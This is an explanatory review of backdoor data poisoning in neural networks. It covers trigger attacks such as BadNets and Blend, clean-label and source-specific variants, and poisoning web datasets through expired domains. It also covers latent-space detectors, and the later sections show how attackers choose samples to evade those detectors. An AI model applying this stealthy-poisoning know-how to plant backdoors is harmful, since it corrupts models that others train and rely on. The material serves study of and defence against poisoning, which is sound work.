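# Backdoor poisoning of neural networks: how attackers choose the samples, how poisoned data is hidden, and how defenders look for it

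## How poisoned training data puts a backdoor in a network

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a neural network during training. The trained network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives the output the attacker chose. The name comes from computer security, where a backdoor is code that lets in anyone who knows a secret, such as a password. In a neural network, the backdoor is stored in a large number of numerical weights, so defenders can't find it by looking for a line of code. The attacker usually shapes those weights by altering a small part of the training data, which is called data poisoning.

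Much of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier of street signs, for instance, labels ordinary signs about as well as one without a backdoor, but it labels a stop sign "speed limit" when the sign has a yellow sticker on it.

### The attack step by step

Let *D* be the clean training set, a list of pairs (*x*, *y*) where *x* is an input and *y* is its correct label. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that fits most attacks of this kind. With the victim's part included, the steps are as follows.

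1. The attacker chooses a subset *U* of *D*. The poisoning rate is *p* = |*U*|/|*D*|, so 500 images out of 50,000 give a rate of 1%. Random choice was long the default.
2. The attacker adds the trigger. A trigger function *G* turns each chosen input *x* into *G*(*x*), which differs from *x* by no more than some small distance.
3. The attacker sets the label of each altered input to the target class, the label that triggered inputs should later receive. In some attacks the chosen inputs already carry that label.
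4. The attacker releases the data, for example by uploading it to a public collection.
5. The victim trains a network on the poisoned set in the usual way.
6. At test time, the attacker presents an input with the trigger on it.

Papers calculate the poisoning rate differently. Some attacks overwrite the chosen images, while others keep the originals and add poisoned copies, which enlarges the training set. If the added copies equal 10% of the original set, they make up only about 9% of the data the victim trains on.

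### Why the network learns the trigger

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels. For classifiers, the usual loss on one image is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the labelled class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. In *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Han and colleagues write the victim's objective as the sum of a loss over the poisoned samples and a loss over the clean ones. The victim can't tell the two groups apart, and ordinary training lowers both losses.

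An attacker might add 500 pictures of cats, trucks and frogs to the training data, each with a small white square in the corner and the label "airplane". A network that has learned only what cats, trucks and frogs look like gets all 500 wrong, with a high loss on each. It could memorise every picture, but the square alone predicts the label on all of them, so weights that respond to the square remove the loss on all 500 at once. If the square never appears on clean images, those weights barely harm the network's fit to the rest of the data.

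Backdoor poisoning doesn't depend on deep networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoor tests on two simple image sets, with learners that include a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a linear support vector machine. With no defence, the learners put 96.7% to 100% of triggered images in the target class. On handwritten digits, accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. Any learner flexible enough to use the trigger can fit the poisoned data better by using it, though these tests went up to a poisoning rate of 20%, far more than most attackers could hope to control.

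### A patch and a faint overlay

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the first well-known construction, uses a patch as its trigger. In its experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the patch was either one bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images. Gu and colleagues copied randomly chosen training images, added the patch and a new label to each copy, and trained a network on the originals and copies together. They repeated this for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a different target digit. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean data, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits failed to get the attacker's chosen label. In a variant that relabeled every triggered digit as the next one up,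 some filters in the network's first layer responded to the trigger and little else, as the argument from the loss would predict.

Gu and colleagues then tested the attack on photographs of American traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attack's target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed this drop. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

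A patch is easy to see. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the trigger thinly over the whole picture instead, in a construction that later papers call Blend. If *k* is a pattern of the same size as the image *x*, the poisoned image is

α·*k* + (1 − α)·*x*,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. At α = 0.2, an image pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120. When the pattern is random noise, people find the result hard to tell from the original.

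Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a face-recognition network, using about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They added 115 poisoned faces to the training set with the overlay at α = 0.2. When they strengthened the overlay to α = 0.5 at test time, with no defence in place, the network identified 97.43% of triggered faces as the target person. Its accuracy on clean faces was 97.82%, against 97.83% for a network trained without poisoned data. The attack's success depended heavily on the overlay's strength at test time, with the rate falling to 53.74% at α = 0.2 and 1.83% at α = 0.1. An attacker can use a stronger overlay at test time because anyone who inspects the training set sees only the faint version.

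Poisoned images can be a large share of one class even when they are a tiny share of the whole dataset. The poisoning rate here is about 0.02%, but the average person in this collection has fewer than 470 images, so 115 poisoned ones would make up roughly a fifth of the images under a typical target person's name.

The attack's success also depends on the pattern. In a related test, Chen and colleagues drew glasses faintly onto the training faces and at full strength onto the test faces. With 57 poisoned samples, medium-sized purple sunglasses gave a success rate above 90%, while large black-framed glasses gave 7.25%. They guessed that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the face and so give the network more to learn from.

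### Changed labels and correct labels

BadNets and Blend are both dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker changes both the input and its label. This ties the trigger strongly to the target class, and *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) notes that such attacks typically achieve high success rates. Their weakness is that a person checking the data can spot a wrong label, such as "airplane" on a picture of a cat, even without noticing the trigger.

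In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only correctly labeled inputs, and the labels still fit afterward. To make "airplane" the target class, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of airplanes and leaves the labels alone. The network then has to learn the backdoor without any explicit inconsistency between input and label, as *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) puts it in its definition. This is harder because the wings and fuselage already predict "airplane", so the loss on these pictures is low before the network has learned anything about the trigger.

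### What the attacker can see and change

A threat model states what security researchers assume about an attacker. The attackers described here can change only the training data. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the victim's network nor any of the victim's training images, and who can only add a few images, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team could. The attacker that He and colleagues assume is stronger and can read the clean training set and modify part of it, but knows nothing about how the victim will train. Wu, Han and colleagues test both this black-box case and a white-box case, in which the attacker also knows the victim's architecture and training settings.

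In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays a cloud provider to train a network, gets the finished weights back, and checks them on some held-out images. A malicious provider can change the data, change the training settings, or write the weights by hand. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs many attacks against many defences, separates data poisoning from attacks that control training, and puts BadNets in the first group. That fits the way the attack is built, with patched images and new labels, although Gu and colleagues also adjusted the step size and batch size in some runs to get the training to converge. The distinction matters to defenders because someone who trains on data from strangers can search that data for poison, while a customer who receives only a finished network has no training data to search.

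An outsider can alter the data in some large collections of images from the web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied datasets that their maintainers publish as lists of links with captions, which means each user has to download the images separately. Some of the linked domains have since expired, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought a few domains to count the downloads but served no poisoned images. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used this attack and found none.

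Someone who buys a domain that hosts training images can replace the images but not their captions. The swap usually makes the caption wrong without anyone editing it, so most such attacks are not clean-label. For example, a picture of a cat with a patch might now appear under the caption "airplane". An attacker who picks captions that suit the target class gets much of what a dirty-label attack needs.

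There is direct evidence that unwanted text gets into training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI run to waste crawlers' time or feed them false content. They found 564 such documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and one page in FineWeb, a dataset for training language models. None of this material was a backdoor. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate from simulations that an attempt to plant a comment on a crawled page has about a 0.13% chance of getting it into a training set. The chance is low because most pages have no comment section, and filters remove most of the pages that do.

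### Confidence, boundaries and latent representations

An attacker who can't see the victim's network can train a substitute, called a surrogate model. Suppose the victim will train an unknown network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker downloads the same photographs, trains a surrogate on them, and uses its outputs to score each photograph as a candidate for poisoning. The attacker assumes that roughly the same photographs will be easy or hard for both networks to classify.

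The simplest score comes from the surrogate's output layer. A classifier computes one raw number per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each number and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities, called confidence scores, measure how the network splits its prediction among the classes, and they may not match how often it is right.

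If someone slowly morphs a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, the classifier's answer flips at some point. The decision boundary is the set of all such points. Real photographs can also lie near it. If the target class is "dog" and the surrogate model scores a cat picture 0.48 for "cat" and 0.46 for "dog", that picture is a boundary sample.

The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between the pixels and the probabilities. The vector of activations for one input, usually taken from the layer before the output, is that input's latent representation. The digit network in BadNets takes in 784 pixels, reduces them to 512 activations and outputs 10 probabilities, so a digit's latent representation is a list of 512 numbers. Two images that look quite different can have similar latent representations if the network treats them alike.

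Defenders can learn very little from raw pixels. When Chen and colleagues tried removing the 5% of training images farthest, pixel by pixel, from the average image, they caught none of the poisoned samples in two of their attacks. A popular family of detectors therefore looks for outliers among latent representations instead.

### Measuring an attack and a detector

Two numbers describe how well an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the network assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger, and a good attack leaves it unchanged. Counting rules can differ. Chen and colleagues, for example, counted a face as recognised only when the network's confidence exceeded 0.85, which made their measure of success stricter than a plain count.

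When a detector searches a training set, its true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean samples it flags by mistake. Both rates can look excellent even when most of the flagged samples are clean, because clean samples are so much more common. For example, if 100 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag about 95 poisoned images and 2,495 clean ones.

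| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 2,495 | 47,405 | 49,900 |
| Total | 2,590 | 47,410 | 50,000 |

Of the 2,590 flagged images, 95 (3.7%) are poisoned, so someone checking them by hand would look at about 27 images for each poisoned one. For half of the flagged images to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.2%. Defenders don't usually know the target class, but if they did, they could search that class alone. In a set with ten equal classes, that search would raise about 250 false alarms, and 28% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

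The victim could discard everything the detector flags without checking it, which would lose 5% of the clean data and leave five poisoned images. Whether five are enough depends on the attack. Chen and colleagues needed only five poisoned samples among some 600,000 for a backdoor tied to one particular photograph, and it worked every time they tried it, but they needed about fifty for triggers that work on any face. To find out whether five are enough, the victim has to retrain on the filtered set and test the new network with the trigger, but may not know the trigger. Researchers who planted the trigger themselves can run this test, and the attack success rate after filtering can be very different from the rate before it.

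## Finding poisoned samples in a model's internal representations

A defender who distrusts a training set can train a network on it and then examine how the network represents each sample. Suppose an attacker has added a trigger to some cat images and labelled them "airplane". The network recognises these cats by the trigger and the real airplanes by their shape. If that difference shows in the latent representations, the samples labelled "airplane" will fall into two groups, and the smaller group is probably the poison. This method assumes that poisoned and clean samples have distinguishable representations, which researchers call latent separability. The assumption is plausible for a network that has learned a backdoor, but training does not guarantee it.

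### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) turned the idea into a short procedure. The defender needs the training set and an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples.

1. Train a network on the whole suspect set.
2. Take all samples with one label and collect their latent representations, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ.
3. Compute the mean of these vectors and subtract it from each of them.
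4. Find the direction *v*, a vector of length 1, along which the centred vectors vary most. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives it.
5. Score each sample by its squared projection, ((*h*ᵢ − mean)·*v*)², which measures how far the sample lies from the mean along *v*.
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the upper bound.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

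A compact group of poisoned samples some distance from the clean ones stretches the cloud of points toward itself. If it stretches the cloud enough, *v* points toward the poisoned samples, and they get the highest scores.

The defender doesn't know the target class, so the procedure removes images from every label. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 250 poisoned images, that means 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is 7% of the clean data.

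### How distance and number decide the outcome

Let ε be the share of poisoned samples within one label, and *d* the distance between the average clean vector and the average poisoned vector. If both groups have variance *s*² along the line that joins the two averages, the total variance along that line is

*s*² + ε(1 − ε)·*d*².

This is a special case of an identity that Tran and colleagues use in their proof. The second term is the poison's contribution, which must be large enough to make this line the direction of greatest variance.

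If a label has 5,000 clean and 100 poisoned samples and *s*² is 1, then ε is 100/5,100, or about 0.0196, and ε(1 − ε) is about 0.0192. A poisoned group 10 units away adds 1.92, for a total of 2.92. At 3 units it adds only 0.17, for a total of 1.17.

Clean images also differ. Some airplanes fill the frame and others are tiny, and the variance along that direction might be 1.5. With the poison at 10 units, *v* still points at the poison. At 3 units, it points from small airplanes to large ones, and the scores measure how large the airplane looks. If apparent size varies as much among the poisoned samples as among the clean ones, removing the 150 highest-scoring samples catches about three of the 100 poisoned samples, no more than random removal would.

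The variance that the poison adds changes with both quantities:

| Poisoned samples among 5,000 clean | 3 units away | 5 units away | 10 units away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 1.92 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 2.07 | 8.26 |

The poison has to add more than 0.5 to the variance along its direction to exceed the variance along the natural direction. A hundred samples are enough at a distance of about 5.1 units, but at 3 units it takes about 314. Doubling the distance quadruples the added variance, while doubling a small number of samples only about doubles it.

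Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if *d*² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With σ² = 1.5, the example would need a distance of about 21 units, which is far more than the method needs in practice. A defender also can't check the condition without knowing which samples are poisoned.

In the original tests on CIFAR-10, the triggers were single pixels or small X and L shapes, and the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, about 0.5% or 1% of the training set. With no defence, 74.2% to 99.9% of triggered images went to the target class. After filtering and retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points above the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake. The filter did worst against a grey pixel on airplanes labelled as birds, missing 57 of 250 poisoned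 images. The network had also learned this attack least well, with a 74.2% success rate. Whenever the undefended attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, at most four poisoned images survived the filter. A trigger that the network relies on heavily seems to leave a larger gap between the representations of poisoned and clean images, which makes a strong attack harder to hide.

Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class to test whether a more varied class would hide the poison. They labelled poisoned images of cars as pets, and the filter removed all of them.

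### Deciding whether a label is poisoned at all

Spectral signatures ranks the samples within each label but doesn't determine whether the label contains poisoned samples. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, published the same month, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced a method that tries to do so. They developed it in parallel with spectral signatures, and it avoids the fixed quota.

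Activation clustering takes the activations of the last hidden layer and compresses each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent directions in the data. It then applies k-means with *k* = 2 to each label. This algorithm divides the points into two clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its own cluster. It always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so the defender needs a way to tell whether the smaller one is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues proposed three:

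- Compare the sizes. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30. In a class with 15% poison, one cluster held about 15% of the samples.
- Compute a silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned classes mostly scored 0.15 or more and clean ones at most 0.11, but a poisoned class of warning signs scored 0.09, the same as without poison.
- Train a new network without the suspect cluster, and have it classify that cluster. Clean images mostly get their own label back, while triggered stop signs come back as stop signs. Then divide the number that get their own label by the number that go to the most common other class. Poisoned clusters scored 0.13 or less in the tests, and clean ones 3.5 or more.

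The retraining test was the most reliable, but it requires an extra training run and works only against dirty-label attacks. In a clean-label attack, the new network would probably assign the poisoned images the label they already have, so the cluster would pass as clean.

When 10% of each MNIST class was poisoned, clustering the model's internal representations separated poisoned from clean digits with nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. The results were as good on road signs and on film reviews with a made-up signature as the trigger. All these tests used a lot of poison, at least about a tenth of the target class.

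Small groups are harder for k-means to separate because it minimises the squared distance from each sample to the centre of its cluster. In the example with 100 poisoned samples at 3 units, splitting them off lowers the average squared distance by 0.17, while cutting a bell-shaped clean group of variance 1 down the middle lowers it by about 0.64. K-means therefore cuts the clean group in half and leaves the poisoned samples mixed in with clean ones.

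### SPECTRE removes the natural variation first

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) addressed the masking problem in *SPECTRE*. They found that poison often lies in directions where clean data varies little, so a search along the direction of greatest variance misses it. They therefore whiten the data, rescaling it so that clean samples have variance 1 in every direction.

In the example at 3 units, whitening reduces the natural direction from 1.5 to 1 and leaves the poison's direction at 1.17, so *v* now points along the latter. The two groups still overlap. If both are bell-shaped, removing the top 150 samples catches about 70 of the 100 poisoned ones, up from three, but it leaves about 30 in the set and also removes about 80 clean samples.

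The defender needs to know how the clean data varies, but has only clean and poisoned samples mixed together. Whitening with the covariance of the whole label would remove the poison's extra 0.17 too. Hayase and colleagues instead use a robust estimator, which recovers the mean and covariance of the majority even when a small share of the samples is corrupt. Its guarantee assumes bell-shaped clean data and a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Their networks gave 4,096 activations per image, so CIFAR-10's 5,000 images per label are far too few. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the data to the *k* directions in which it varies most. If *k* is too small, this can discard the direction that shows the poison, and if it is too large, the estimator becomes unreliable. One moderate choice, *k* = 60, failed completely in a test, so Hayase and colleagues added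 a procedure for choosing *k*.

SPECTRE also changes the scoring, because an attacker can give half of the poisoned samples one trigger pixel and the other half a different one, so that no single direction captures all of them. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) had already criticised outlier scores that rely on one direction for this reason. SPECTRE adapts that paper's remedy by adding up a sample's squared projections over all directions, with more weight on those where the whitened data still varies too much. A direction with variance 1 gets weight 1, and the highest-variance direction gets *e*⁴, or about 55. In one test with 250 poisoned samples split between two trigger pixels, scoring by the highest-variance direction alone left 97 of them in the data, scoring by plain squared length left 69, and the weighted score left 30.

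Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with spectral signatures on CIFAR-10 under a one-pixel attack. Spectral signatures removed the backdoor when there were 512 or more poisoned samples. With 64 to 256, it removed clean images instead, and the attack succeeded more often than with no defence. The attack is already effective in that range, with a 63% success rate from 125 poisoned samples without filtering. SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every number of poisoned samples tested. Tran and colleagues had used spectral signatures to catch most of 250 poisoned images in each of their attacks, so the number below which the method fails evidently varies between set-ups.

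### SCAn compares each class with the others

The methods described so far suit triggers that work on any image. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can make a trigger work only on images from one source class by also adding some correctly labelled images from other classes that contain the trigger. The network then has to use both the trigger and the image's content, and the vectors for poisoned images mix with those for clean images of the target class.

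Their detector, SCAn, treats a latent vector as the sum of the class's identity, such as "stop sign", and variation in lighting, angle and so on. It assumes that this variation has the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates the variation from a small trusted set of clean images (a later section covers trusted data). SCAn then tests whether one centre or two better explain the vectors under each label. For each sample, it subtracts the squared distance to the nearer of two fitted centres from the squared distance to the label's single centre, with both distances in units of the estimated variation. The label's score is the sum of these differences.

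Two centres always fit a little better than one, so a raw score means little on its own. SCAn measures how far each label's score lies from the median of all labels and flags the outliers. It can therefore detect a poisoned label even when the label's two groups overlap too much for k-means to separate. An attacker can make this comparison unreliable by targeting many classes at once. With 1% of the training set as trusted data, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when there were eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class.

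Tang and colleagues tested SCAn against activation clustering on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images, and on CIFAR-10. Against ordinary triggers, both methods found 95% of the poisoned classes without flagging a clean one. To find 95% of the classes poisoned with source-specific triggers, activation clustering also had to flag 77.5% of the clean classes on GTSRB and 21.1% on CIFAR-10, while SCAn flagged 0.15% and 0%. These percentages count whole classes, so they aren't comparable with rates for individual images.

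### When latent separability fails

Every method here needs some trace of the poison in the latent vectors, however differently they search for it. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues describe the field as an arms race in which new attacks quickly break the assumptions behind each defence, and attackers have had years to work on this one. Separability can fail in several ways:

- The trigger makes little difference to the latent vectors. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case where clustering can't separate the groups well.
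- The poisoned samples already resemble the target class. An attacker can arrange this with boundary samples, or with triggers and labels designed for the purpose. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) ran spectral signatures on classes with 100 poisoned images each, let it flag 135, and even told it which class to search. For most pairs of classes it found none of the 100, and for the best pair almost half.
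- The poisoned samples have little in common with each other, so they form a scatter rather than a group.
- The clean class contains natural subgroups that lie further apart than the poison does.
- The poison isn't a minority. If half or more of a label's samples are poisoned, the clean ones can look like the outliers.
- The defender examines the wrong layer. Tran and colleagues got their best results slightly before the end of the network, while Chen, Carvalho and colleagues did best with the last hidden layer alone.

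FLARE, which Hou, Luo and colleagues published in 2025, addresses the uncertainty over which layers to examine by pooling activations from many of them. It then looks for a subset of features in which poisoned samples separate from clean ones. This could expose a trigger that leaves little trace in the final layers but a clearer one earlier. The method needs no trusted clean data.

### Recent comparisons

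The results above date from 2018 to 2021 and mostly concern simple triggers. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran SCAn, SPECTRE and FLARE against up to twelve attacks on the image sets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). Most poisoning rates were 1% or 5%, and the lowest was 0.1%. Each cell below gives the average true positive rate, then the average false positive rate, over individual images.

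| Dataset | Attacks | SCAn | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 40.0% / 0.0% | 86.0% / 3.1% | 41.3% / 10.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 65.9% / 0.0% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 52.7% / 1.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 65.7% / 0.0% | 66.1% / 0.3% | 33.3% / 0.3% |

Yang and colleagues were testing their own detector, so they had no reason to tune the competing ones carefully. They also gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned samples, which a real defender wouldn't know. They didn't include spectral signatures or activation clustering in the comparison.

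SCAn and FLARE each tended to find either most of the poisoned images or few to none, so their averages describe almost no individual test. In 17 of the 30 tests, SCAn found at least 90% of the poisoned images with practically no false alarms, and in the other 13 it failed to identify the poisoned class. FLARE found at least 88% in 13 tests and at most 7% in the other 17. Against one attack on CIFAR-10 that hides a different faint pattern in each image, FLARE flagged half of the clean images and under 1% of the poisoned ones, as if it had found two groups and picked the wrong one. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%, both detectors failed even against BadNets, the oldest attack in the set. SCAn didn't identify the poisoned class, and FLARE found 7% of the poisoned images.

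On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE caught 83% to 100% of the poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 1%, with a false positive rate of at most 0.17%. Against WaNet, which bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, it caught only 54% at a poisoning rate of 5%. Its average false positive rate comes almost entirely from one attack, listed at 32.9%. That would be about 15,600 clean images, three times as many as the target class contains, so the listed rate is inconsistent with searching only that class.

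SPECTRE did no better than random selection in four tests on CIFAR-100. Each class has only 500 clean training images, so a poisoning rate of 5% adds about 2,500 poisoned images to the target class. The reported rates imply that SPECTRE flagged about 2,500 of those 3,000 images. Picking 2,500 at random would catch 83% of the poison, and SPECTRE caught 82% to 83% in all three tests at that rate. With the Blend attack at 1%, the class had about as many poisoned images as clean ones, and SPECTRE caught 20% of the poison where a random pick would have caught half. SPECTRE assumes that poisoned images are a small minority of the class, which was not true in these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how it handles a few hidden samples.

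SCAn's failure against the source-specific attack it was built to catch is the hardest result to explain. Yang and colleagues report that it missed the target class on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 they used 2% poisoned images and 3% correctly labelled triggered ones, the same proportions Tang and colleagues used when they reported near-perfect detection. But the networks differed, and Yang and colleagues supplied 300 trusted images, while Tang and colleagues used 1,000. Either difference might explain the failure, and nobody has published a test that would settle which.

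Filtering can also remove a lot of clean data. Meta-Sift, an earlier study cited in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), tested five ways of picking out clean CIFAR-10 images without any verified examples. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack.

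## Choosing samples that make the attack strongest

Most detectors that search latent representations do worse as the number of poisoned samples falls, so an attacker who gets the same effect from fewer samples is harder to catch. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker can put the trigger on any image outside the target class. Attackers usually choose these images at random, as if all of them were equally useful.

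Some poisoned samples strengthen the attack more than others, because a network learns little from a sample it already classifies as labeled. Once it labels a triggered frog "airplane" with a confidence of 0.99, that frog barely changes the weights. A triggered truck with its wheels and cab in plain view may stay difficult for longer, since the network can classify it as an airplane only by giving the trigger more weight than everything else in the picture. The trigger must outweigh the rest of the picture in every test image too, so training images that force the network to rely on it should strengthen the attack more.

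Random selection also gives inconsistent results. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a patch to 23 photographs in Imagenette, a set of ten easily classified ImageNet classes. With no defence in place, choosing the photographs at random gave an average attack success rate of 68.3% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points. Their own selection method raised the average to 96.1% and reduced the standard deviation to 1.7 points.

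### Counting how often the network forgets

In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed what they believed to be the first method for choosing poisoned samples. They borrowed the forgetting event, a measure from research on ordinary training. A forgetting event occurs when a network classifies a sample correctly at one step and wrongly at the next. A poisoned sample counts as correctly classified when the network assigns it to the target class.

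They added 2,500 images with a faint Blend overlay to CIFAR-10, trained a network on the mixture and counted these events. The network never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned samples, forgot 17.0% once and forgot 16.9% at least twice. Xia and colleagues then removed more and more of the poisoned samples, starting with the least forgotten, and measured the attack success rate without a defence:

- Up to 40% removed, the success rate hardly fell.
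- Between 40% and 60%, it began to fall, although every sample removed so far was one the network had never forgotten.
- Beyond 60%, as forgotten samples began to go, it fell quickly.

Random removal lowered the success rate from the start. An extended version of the work, *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023), also tested removing the most forgotten samples first, which lowered the success rate the most. The count clearly helps predict a sample's value, but the decline between 40% and 60% means that samples with a count of zero can still be useful.

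An attacker might poison a great many images in a trial run, count the forgetting events and keep the images with the highest counts. This fails because a larger number of poisoned samples makes the trigger easier to learn. When Xia and colleagues enlarged the trial set, the number of samples forgotten more than once stayed about the same, and almost all the extra samples were ones the network never forgot. Small trial sets show the differences between samples but cover few candidates. The filtering-and-updating strategy therefore works through many small sets:

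1. Poison a random pool of images, as many as the final attack will use.
2. Train a network from scratch on the clean data and the pool, counting forgetting events.
3. Drop the half of the pool with the fewest events.
4. Refill the pool with randomly chosen new images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, ten times in all.

With a pool of 500, the method scores at most 2,750 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Its last step refills the pool, so half of the final pool has never been scored. Li, Xia and colleagues offer schedules that shrink the replaced share to 10% by the last round, which would leave fewer unscored images in the final pool.

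Each round in the original experiments took 60 epochs (passes through the training data), so a full search took 600. Xia and colleagues gave random selection the same computing time by running it 30 times and their own method three times, then compared the best run of each. With no defence and an attacker who knew the victim's training settings, their method needed 25% to 53% fewer poisoned samples than random selection to reach the same success rate on CIFAR-10, and 26% to 32% fewer on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. When the victim used other networks or training settings, the reduction ranged from 9% to 59% across the two datasets.

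The selected images came disproportionately from classes that resemble the target. When the target class was "truck", cars were selected most often. To test whether this class mix explained the gain, Xia and colleagues drew random images in the same proportions. The success rate was, on average, within 0.1 percentage points of that for ordinary random selection, so the advantage comes from the individual images.

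### Measuring the distance to the target class

Forgetting counts take a lot of computation, and they are also coarse because they are whole numbers, so many samples tie. Wu, Han and colleagues replaced them with a continuous score that can be computed from a barely trained network. Each sample has a gradient, which is the vector of rates at which its loss changes with each weight. A training step moves the weights against the sum of these gradients. A sample with a longer gradient moves the weights further, so they argue that the attacker should look for poisoned samples with long gradients.

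Let *z*ₖ be the network's raw output for class *k*, and *p*ₖ the confidence score that softmax computes from the raw outputs. Let *t* be the one-hot target vector, which has a 1 for the target class and 0 everywhere else. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the weights is

∇ℓ = Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂*z*ₖ)·∇*z*ₖ.

With the usual loss for classifiers, ∂ℓ/∂*z*ₖ equals *p*ₖ − *t*ₖ, so the length of the gradient is

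‖∇ℓ‖ = ‖Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *t*ₖ)·∇*z*ₖ‖.

The terms ∇*z*ₖ are expensive, since each has as many entries as the network has weights. Wu, Han and colleagues drop them and keep only the first factor. The result is the representation distance score:

RD = ‖*p* − *t*‖ = √(Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *t*ₖ)²).

Suppose the classes are airplane, cat and dog, and the target is airplane. If the network gives a cat image with the trigger the probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is √(0.81 + 0.64 + 0.01), or about 1.21 out of a maximum of √2. If the network has already learned to give it 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is about 0.12.

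Dropping the ∇*z*ₖ terms would be harmless if they all had the same length and were at right angles to each other, for every image. Real networks don't guarantee this. The shortcut is nearly exact for the weights of the last layer alone, because the gradient's length there is the RD score times the length of the latent vector. The earlier layers have no such simple relation, and Wu, Han and colleagues give no bound on the error.

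The search uses the same filtering and refilling, with ten rounds on CIFAR-10. Each round needs only 6 epochs of training, or 60 in total. The paper lists 30 epochs per round for the forgetting score, or 300 in total, although the caption to its CIFAR-10 comparison gives 50. With either figure, the forgetting score needs at least five times as many epochs.

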